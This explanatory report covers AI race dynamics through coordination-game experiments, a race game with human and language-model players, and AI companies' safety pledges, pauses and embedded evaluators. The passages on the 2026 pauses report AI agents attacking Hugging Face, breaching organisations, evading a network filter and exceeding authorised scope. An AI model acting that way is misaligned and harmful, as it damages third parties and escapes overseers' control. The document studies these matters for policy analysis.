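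If the others will pick either 7 or 1, picking 7 is better only if there is at least an even chance that all of them will pick 7. With 14 others who choose independently, a player has to be about 95% sure of each, compared with 50% for a single partner. The large groups soon settled on the lowest number. Pairs behaved very differently, although Blume and Ortmann think much of the difference came from how the experimenters matched players. People who keep the same partner can build trust.

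Blume and Ortmann then tried the game with groups of nine at the University of Pittsburgh. In eight of the 12 groups, everyone sent a message before each round saying which number they planned to pick, and everyone saw how many people had sent each number. These messages helped groups reach the best outcome, even though Aumann's objection to bare promises applies to this game because every player wants the others to pick high numbers.

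Charging people to play can also help them coordinate. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned the right to play before each round, and the players then coordinated on the best outcome, 7. If the right to play costs $1.25, a buyer can profit only if the group settles on 7, so everyone can infer that the other buyers expect it to. A high entry fee for an AI agreement might similarly reassure its members. But a developer that refused to pay could still race, whereas people who lost the auction could not play.

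### One message or two

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) compared messages from one player with messages from both. In its version of the stag hunt, the hare was worth the same whatever the other player did, and hunting the deer made sense only if a player was at least 80% confident that the other would hunt it too. Without messages, 30 participants played 22 rounds and overwhelmingly chose the hare. When both players sent messages, they reached the best outcome, but messages from only one player were not always enough.

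The second message probably helped because a lone sender has to guess whether the receiver believed the message. At a threshold of 80%, a little doubt is enough to make the sender choose the hare. In other games, which included a cooperative option, Cooper and colleagues found that one-way messages helped but two-way messages did not always help.

The fixed value of the hare also meant that players had no reason to lie. Clark, Kay and Sefton's players did have a reason to lie, and two-way messages worked much less well. But Charness used the same payoffs as Clark, Kay and Sefton and got high cooperation from one-way messages. So it is unclear whether two-way messages are generally better than one-way messages, though all of these experiments found that messages affect what people do.

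### A race between two companies

In AI development, unlike in these games, choices affect who is ahead later. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tried to capture this with a short version of the race that Han and colleagues had used to model safety agreements, but without the agreements. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment.

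Two players act as rival companies. In every round, each chooses between safe development (restraint) and unsafe development (racing), then sees what the other chose. Restraint moves a player forward by 1 step and racing by 1.5. Each player also earns 1 point per round if both choose restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, that player earns 2.4 points and the other earns 0.6. The game lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, and averages nine rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

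Players who race risk their own earnings. A winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned in the game. The chance of a setback is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner raced. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who raced in half the rounds faces a 30% risk. Tied players face the same kind of risk, but a loser faces none.

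Within a single round, racing always earns 1.4 points more than restraint, and both players are better off if both race. A single round is therefore neither an assurance game nor a prisoner's dilemma. The danger arises only at the end of the game, so it changes the incentives for the whole game. The table gives average total payoffs for players who make the same choice in every round, followed by how often participants actually raced after the first round.

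| Maximum risk | Both hold back (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Hold back alone (S) | Game | Participants' choices to race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Both prefer to race | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game, threshold 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game, threshold 3% | 56% |

If players had to commit to one choice, the two higher risks would thus produce assurance games. But participants could change their choice in every round, which makes restraint harder to sustain. A player whose rival always holds back can race once, hold back afterwards and win by half a step. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, that strategy yields about 99 points, compared with 59 for a tie. The experiment is therefore not a pure test of assurance, because a player who was certain of a rival's restraint would still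 do better by racing once than by always holding back.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would race less at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They later added the 10% treatment, in which people raced more, by about a third of a standard deviation. They had also expected people's attitudes to risk to affect how often they raced, but participants' choices among six gambles did not predict how they played.

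### Following the rival

The rival's previous move predicted participants' choices better. In one analysis, the odds that a participant would race were 2.4 times as high after the rival had raced as after the rival had held back. A participant who raced half the time after the rival held back would therefore race about 70% of the time after the rival raced. People who raced in the first round were also somewhat more likely to race later.

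The evidence that people race more when they fall behind is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. When both players had just held back, each step of lead reduced a participant's odds of racing by about a quarter, which would lower a 50% chance to 43%. This result was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Among participants who had just raced, those further ahead were estimated to race slightly more. Winners also raced more often than losers, which is expected because racing moves players forward faster.

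Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these findings came from exploratory analyses and do not establish cause and effect. A participant may seem to copy the rival when both are reacting to something from several rounds earlier. In the regression they had planned in advance, the rival's racing raised the odds of racing by only about a third for participants who had just held back, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

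To explain the pattern, they built an evolutionary model in which players tend to copy success, as in Han and colleagues' simulations. It has four strategies:

- always hold back;
- always race;
- hold back in the first round, then copy the rival's last move;
- race in the first round, then copy the rival's last move.

When players reliably imitate success, the best strategy is constant racing at a maximum risk of 10%, racing first and then copying the other player at 60%, and holding back first and then copying the other player at 90%. Two players who race first and then copy each other will race in every round, so the outcomes at 10% and 60% look almost the same.

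The strategy that does best at 90% succeeds partly because the game's rules make it safer to lose on purpose. Against a player that always races, it holds back once and then races too, so it stays half a step behind and never risks a setback. A real developer could not protect itself from a rival's AI disaster by coming second.

The model predicts the direction of the results better than their size. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the model and reports predicted racing rates of 99%, 98% and 2% for the three risk levels, while the participants' rates were 64%, 56% and 56%. Fernández Domingos and Han got a better fit by assuming that players hardly respond to payoffs. In that version, a player copies someone who earns 50 points more only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The fit is therefore weak evidence that people used these four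 strategies.

### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues also had seven language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, play the game against copies of themselves. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each played 30 two-player games. The table shows how often each model raced in the first five rounds and which piece of information best predicted its next choice.

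| Player | Choices to race | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Being ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing clear |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

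GPT-5.4-nano raced about as often as people did, but its choices depended little on what its rival did. Each model also played much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues identified 11 common patterns of play in the first five rounds, and people used all of them. GPT-5-nano followed one of three patterns in 95% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 always followed one of two.

Claude Opus 5 raced almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was high. These choices give two players the highest combined earnings if they have to make the same choice throughout. But Claude only played against copies of itself, so these games don't show how it would do against a more aggressive player.

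In games with three to five players, Pham and colleagues tested only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano raced in 16%, 27% and 22% of choices with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with group size. These rates are weak evidence about the effect of group size itself, because adding players also changed the payoffs and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten games.

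A company or government that delegated such decisions would therefore get very different behaviour depending on the model it chose. Predictability could be an advantage, since a rival that knew how the model tended to behave would have less to guess. But a rival that verified which model a developer used could still be badly wrong about what it would do, because behaviour also depends on the model's instructions. When Pham and colleagues changed their description of the company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk, racing rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

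It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model that was not among the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the game and 17% of questions about expected payoffs. The seven models did not take this test and may well do better. Before delegating a decision about restraint to a model, a government would want to know that it can track who is ahead.

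### What volunteers can show about companies and states

Fernández Domingos and Han recommend that governments reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation. Their experiment does not test this advice, because every pair faced the same competition. Participants also had no way to send messages, sign agreements or punish a rival that broke one.

The prize was worth £2, and no participant could earn a bonus of more than £5. Someone might race at those stakes out of curiosity or boredom, while a company's directors would consult engineers and lawyers first. However, Dal Bó and colleagues found that students played the same way under a payment method that removed any reason to be cautious about money, which suggests that something other than dislike of risk kept them from cooperating.

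The results most likely to carry over are comparisons that recur in different experiments: people hold back more when the belief threshold is lower, cooperate more easily when they can communicate, and tend to race when a rival does. Fernández Domingos and Han note that many people also copy their partner's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The percentages are much less likely to carry over, since even playing several games at once changed them a great deal.

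Laboratory games can also show that a race can happen without anyone having bad intentions. The students at Brown knew that everyone earned most from mutual restraint and that nobody gained by cheating a restrained partner, yet many raced. Companies and states have some advantages over these students, because they know who their rivals are and can negotiate for years. But the players in Van Huyck and colleagues' experiments were uncertain only about each other's choices, as Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*. AI developers may also be wrong about the payoffs, their rivals' aims and how far ahead anyone is.

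Like Yoder and Haynes's students, volunteers in the race experiment accurately saw every move their rival made. AI companies, by contrast, may respond to a rival they wrongly believe is racing, or fail to notice one that is.

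## AI companies' pledges and their record of keeping them

AI companies have made promises meant to last for years, while a promise in a laboratory game has to hold for only a few minutes. Some of the companies' most important promises also depended on what their rivals did.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI was a young non-profit research organisation when it published its Charter in 2018. It worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

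Most conditional commitments are promises to hold back if a rival does too, but OpenAI promised to drop out of the race if a careful rival was winning. A careful company in the lead that believed this promise could have slowed down to test its system without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it.

The Charter left most of the trigger undefined. OpenAI named nobody to judge whether a rival was value-aligned, so it would have to judge for itself, and it had a strong commercial reason to find fault. Nobody can measure a project's chance of success, and rivals keep much of their progress secret. The Charter also didn't define assistance, which might mean lending researchers, handing over computing power or just keeping out of the way. It didn't explain what OpenAI would do if it was equally close itself, or if two careful rivals were equally close. An outsider could hardly ever have shown that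 OpenAI had broken the promise.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause, together with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), set out five new principles and mentioned neither the Charter nor the clause. He expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he named no condition that would commit the company to doing so.

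OpenAI has neither withdrawn nor repeated its promise to step aside. The Charter was still on its website in late June 2026 with the clause intact, but earlier that month OpenAI (2026) had named the five new principles as the guide to its work. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, which goes slightly further than the evidence supports. Altman committed to being transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain whether this one still applies, so a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

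### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, made a more specific promise in September 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to matching its safeguards to what its models could do. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, and left ASL-4 and above for later. Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its safety work fell behind.

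Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. From October 2024, a footnote made one exception for competition, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

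Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy comes from Anthropic, which keeps a public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025 it put ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time, and in the same month amended the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The longer interval and the narrower security requirement may both have been sensible, but each made the policy easier to comply with.

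By February 2026, Anthropic's models were close to a more demanding threshold, which concerned automating AI research. Anthropic reported on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

### What replaced the pledge

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund analysed version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for the research organisation GovAI and considered it the most significant update so far. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they point out that the old policy had included a commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also made three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable"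 models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic has to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
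| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows a significant improvement that would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

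Anthropic says that if it were in the lead, it would delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It does not define a significant lead, and it would decide for itself whether it still had one.

Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a significant lead covers the case where it would lose the least by waiting. It has not promised any delay if a careless competitor is close behind, although close races are the most dangerous ones in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

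The promise about careful competitors fits an assurance game better, because Anthropic offers restraint in return for restraint. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them are being careful, so one secretive company could be enough to release it from the promise.

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by early July. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. In the July version, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases outside the three promises. A rival can learn little from such a statement, because it leaves the company free to continue.

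Anthropic also took on new disclosure duties. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high but goes ahead partly because its own models add relatively little, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. Where that reasoning plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, must approve the report. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information readers need to judge the risk. These duties could help a rival see what Anthropic is doing, but they do not oblige Anthropic to stop.

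### Whether pausing alone makes anyone safer

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others went ahead, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

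In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its case was weak because it was uncertain about the risk.

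The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness and growth. The third was that a company might be unable to meet the requirements for the higher levels on its own. In a report that Anthropic cited, RAND judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

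The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake*, a newsletter essay on the change, calls the argument about unilateral restraint serious but says it proves less than it first appears to. There are good grounds for that reply, because the argument shows that an unconditional pause could backfire, but Anthropic could have kept a broader conditional one. It could have promised, for example, to pause at a stated threshold if named rivals agreed to do the same under inspection. Such a promise would have protected it from careless competitors without making its restraint depend on its own estimate of its lead.

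Any developer that considers itself more careful than average can use this argument to conclude that the world is safer if it keeps going. If all of them do, they all race, and each can point to the others as proof that stopping would have been useless.

The main question is how an additional careful developer affects a race. In the RAND model, a second racer adds no danger. Anthropic goes further and thinks its absence could make the race more dangerous. But if another strong competitor makes the others hurry, its participation may add more risk than its safety research removes. Anthropic can point to some influence on safety policy. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own, and that the principles behind such policies informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Nobody has measured how much its products have sped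 up its rivals.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have safety policies that allow their precautions to depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) presents its precautions partly as recommendations for the whole industry, and warns that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

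OpenAI's clause is more precise than Google DeepMind's. Its trigger, a release, is visible, and the requirement to stay ahead of the careless developer limits how far OpenAI's standards can fall. Google DeepMind's clause has no trigger and no minimum standard. Anthropic's version 3.0 has a different default from both. OpenAI has to justify lowering its requirements, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it has evidence that one of its conditions holds. If nobody knows what a competitor is doing, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place, but Anthropic's promise to delay does not apply.

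A similar condition protects the signers in Han and colleagues' model, but everyone in that model can see who has signed. In the real frameworks, each company decides for itself whether another has behaved badly enough to free it from its pledge. The clauses can also trigger one another. One reckless release could lead OpenAI to lower its requirements, and Google DeepMind could then cite that decision when lowering its own.

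### Pledges with a distant trigger

A company may sincerely make a promise that it will later not want to keep. Economists call this time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a government that wants to keep houses off a flood plain and announces that it will never build flood defences. If people build there anyway, the government will want to protect their houses. People foresee this, so they ignore the announcement.

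Suppose an AI company would gain 3 in trust by promising to pause if its models pass a certain threshold. It would lose 20 by pausing, but it sees only a 10% chance of reaching the threshold in the period it cares about. Its expected loss from keeping the promise is therefore 2, which is less than the gain, so the promise looks worthwhile. Another company secretly plans to break the same promise and would lose 8 in reputation if it did, so its expected loss is only 0.8. Both companies make the promise, so it does not help a rival tell which one would pause.

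If the threshold is reached, a company that only compares its losses will break the promise, because it would lose 8 by breaking it and 20 by keeping it. The promise was easy to make because the threshold was far off. Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy when, by its own description, language models were essentially chat interfaces, and it left the most demanding levels unspecified. It revised the policy when those levels were near.

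The timing fits time inconsistency but does not prove it. In the flood-plain example, the government learns nothing new and changes its mind only because its position has changed. Anthropic cited competition from rivals, which was easy to foresee in 2023, but also things it had learned, such as how hard it is to tell whether a model has passed a threshold. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason contributed, so they cannot be sure how the company would treat its next promise under similar pressure.

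### Whether it helps to revise openly

Anthropic announced and explained the change, published both versions of the policy, and stressed that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels. This may have hurt its reputation less than quietly breaking the old pledge later. Suppose a company loses 4 units of reputation by revising a promise in advance and 8 by breaking it after the trigger. A company that means to break the promise if necessary will revise it early only if it thinks the trigger is more than 50% likely. A company that always keeps its word would instead lose the equivalent of 20 units by keeping the promise after the trigger, so it will revise as soon as the chance exceeds 20%.

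An early revision can therefore be a weak sign of honesty. A company that does not take its promises seriously has less reason to rewrite them, but even a dishonest company would revise a pledge once the condition that triggers it became likely enough.

But honesty isn't enough for rivals, who also need to know whether a company will hold back when doing so is against its interests. Anthropic has shown that it may change its terms first. Its policy requires it to publish a new version no later than the day that version takes effect, so competitors might get no warning. A binding notice period would help. If Anthropic had to give six months' notice before weakening a promise, rivals could rely on that promise for at least that long.

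OpenAI's treatment of the Charter clause has made its behaviour harder to predict than Anthropic's, because its documents don't make clear whether the eight-year-old promise still applies. Anthropic's policy shows which promise the company dropped and what replaced it.

The damage to a company's reputation also depends on who notices. Askell and colleagues explain that markets reward safety when customers can judge it, but that customers will often be unable to judge complex AI systems. Customers may respond more to a visible conflict than to the wording of a policy. According to Desmarais, some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Anthropic's Claude after OpenAI signed a contract with the US Department of War in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to give the government unrestricted military access to its AI, and the government had labelled it a supply chain risk. These events took place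 within days of the revised safety policy. Anthropic's refusal showed that it would accept large losses for some principles, but not that it would give up its place in a race.

### Scores on earlier commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments, including testing systems before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on these commitments to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

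A company that scored zero may still have good security that it does not describe, and publishing the details could help thieves. The scores are therefore a poor measure of what companies do in private. They better reflect how much companies reassure each other, since a rival cannot be reassured by precautions it does not know about. The scores also provide little evidence about pausing, because none of the commitments required a company to stop developing a system that its competitors were also building.

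At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a system at all if they could not keep it below those thresholds. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). So at least eight of the 20 had missed the February 2025 deadline and still had not published one.

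Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. Each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop a system whose risks it cannot contain, and its 2026 policy is in tension with that promise.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their most advanced work after their own systems caused harm or escaped controls. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests.

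| Announced or reported | Company | What it stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and external cybersecurity evaluations | Several weeks for the training |
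| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until confident in additional safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Accounts differ on what led to OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that on 20 September an agent in training had evaded a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. Reuters (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in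 *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

These pauses were real acts of restraint. They showed, better than the earlier pledges had, that the leaders of both companies could stop valuable work when they wanted to, which addresses the worry that a rival may be unable to control its own organisation. They are much weaker evidence about the companies' motives. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop them, so a developer willing to exploit a restrained rival might also have paused.

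The pauses may also show how much a company loses by holding back alone. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI cited this as an example of the need for shared industry standards, so it had some interest in stressing the harm. It could still compete two months later, so a company can evidently survive a pause of a few weeks, although it might not survive a pause of a year.

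There is little sign that OpenAI's pause affected its rivals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access. Companies prepare major releases over months, so neither launch is evidence that these companies tried to exploit the pause. There is also no public sign that either held back because OpenAI had. Anthropic paused in August, shortly after OpenAI, but each company was responding to its own incidents, so the timing does not show that one pause led to the other.

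Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to pace its progress and pledged to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and made the same pledge. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. He thought that older safety frameworks had focused on the release of finished models and paid too little attention to their development. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. The check therefore happens earlier, when the company has less money and pride at stake.

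### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new level of capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they would rather never build it than give up humanity's control over its future. They asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. This commitment has the same weakness as the earlier ones. It demands little of a company until the company believes it could build superintelligence, and each company would decide for itself whether people were still in control.

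The proposed levels could be more useful, because they would apply sooner and to everyone. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's view that shared standards are needed so that careful developers do not suffer "a competitive disadvantage". For the first level, developers would have to show that they can still reliably monitor what their models do. OpenAI suggests defining the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and has pledged to publish its own progress on it.

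Publishing a model's perplexity score would give competitors some of the information they now lack. OpenAI admits that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. But the score measures capability, not whether a developer is keeping an agreement. If all the companies published their scores, those with similar capabilities would also learn how close they were, which could tempt them to cut corners.

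## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

OpenAI's proposed levels would still rely largely on what each developer reported about itself. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to allow outside checks by embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors working inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff.

### From a shared worry to a plan

These promises followed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement in which employees of AI companies called for slower progress. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed it, made a point about common knowledge: a public list of names can matter even if it contains no news. An engineer who worries about the pace may keep quiet because they think engineers at rival companies are not worried. Once people at several companies have signed the same text, their worry is common knowledge. But engineers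 do not usually decide how fast a company goes, and a shared worry does not guarantee that a rival's managers will act on it.

On 12 September the head of Anthropic took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had been badly misaligned, pursuing ends its developers did not intend. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

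He thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He did not ask companies to stop training models, only to take enough time to make them safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company at the frontier of AI gives a team such as METR, the non-profit evaluator, ongoing and "employee-like" access.
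- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei did not insist on this order, but he called embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" of any promise about pace. They would check whether a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

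Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of other companies. The second step's limits on progress depended on the whole industry. This division makes sense in an assurance game. A company that slows down alone loses ground, the worst outcome in the payoff table. A company that is alone in admitting evaluators risks leaks and embarrassment, but it can keep developing at full speed. For the same reason, rivals learn less about a company's willingness to hold back when it admits evaluators than when it slows down.

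### What the other companies promised

On the same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. He too promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company xAI now also goes by SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported in September. An open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), cites posts by Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as calls for companies to embed outside evaluators.

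Altman's promise was the most useful of these to a rival because it specified both an action and a standard of access, so outsiders could later compare it with what OpenAI did. Musk agreed in three words but did not commit his company to anything specific. Hassabis supported the practice but did not say when Google would admit evaluators or what they would see.

In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

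The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported that President Trump called it "morally binding". Its wording on evaluators is also weaker than Altman's. An auditor who visited for a week and read the documents the company handed over could be independent and external without having anything like an employee's access. A company could therefore honour the Accord and still break the September pledge.

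The Accord made it common knowledge among six companies that they all accept the principle of outside assessment. But the companies did not agree on a pace, so the document does little to help a developer predict whether its rivals will hold back.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI delivered

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, described a team of six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

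Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the embedded team of evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic generally withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for competitors, but it says it will try to share details that are important enough. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

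OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their terms differ considerably. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account. Apollo also published its terms, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes the limits on Apollo's access.

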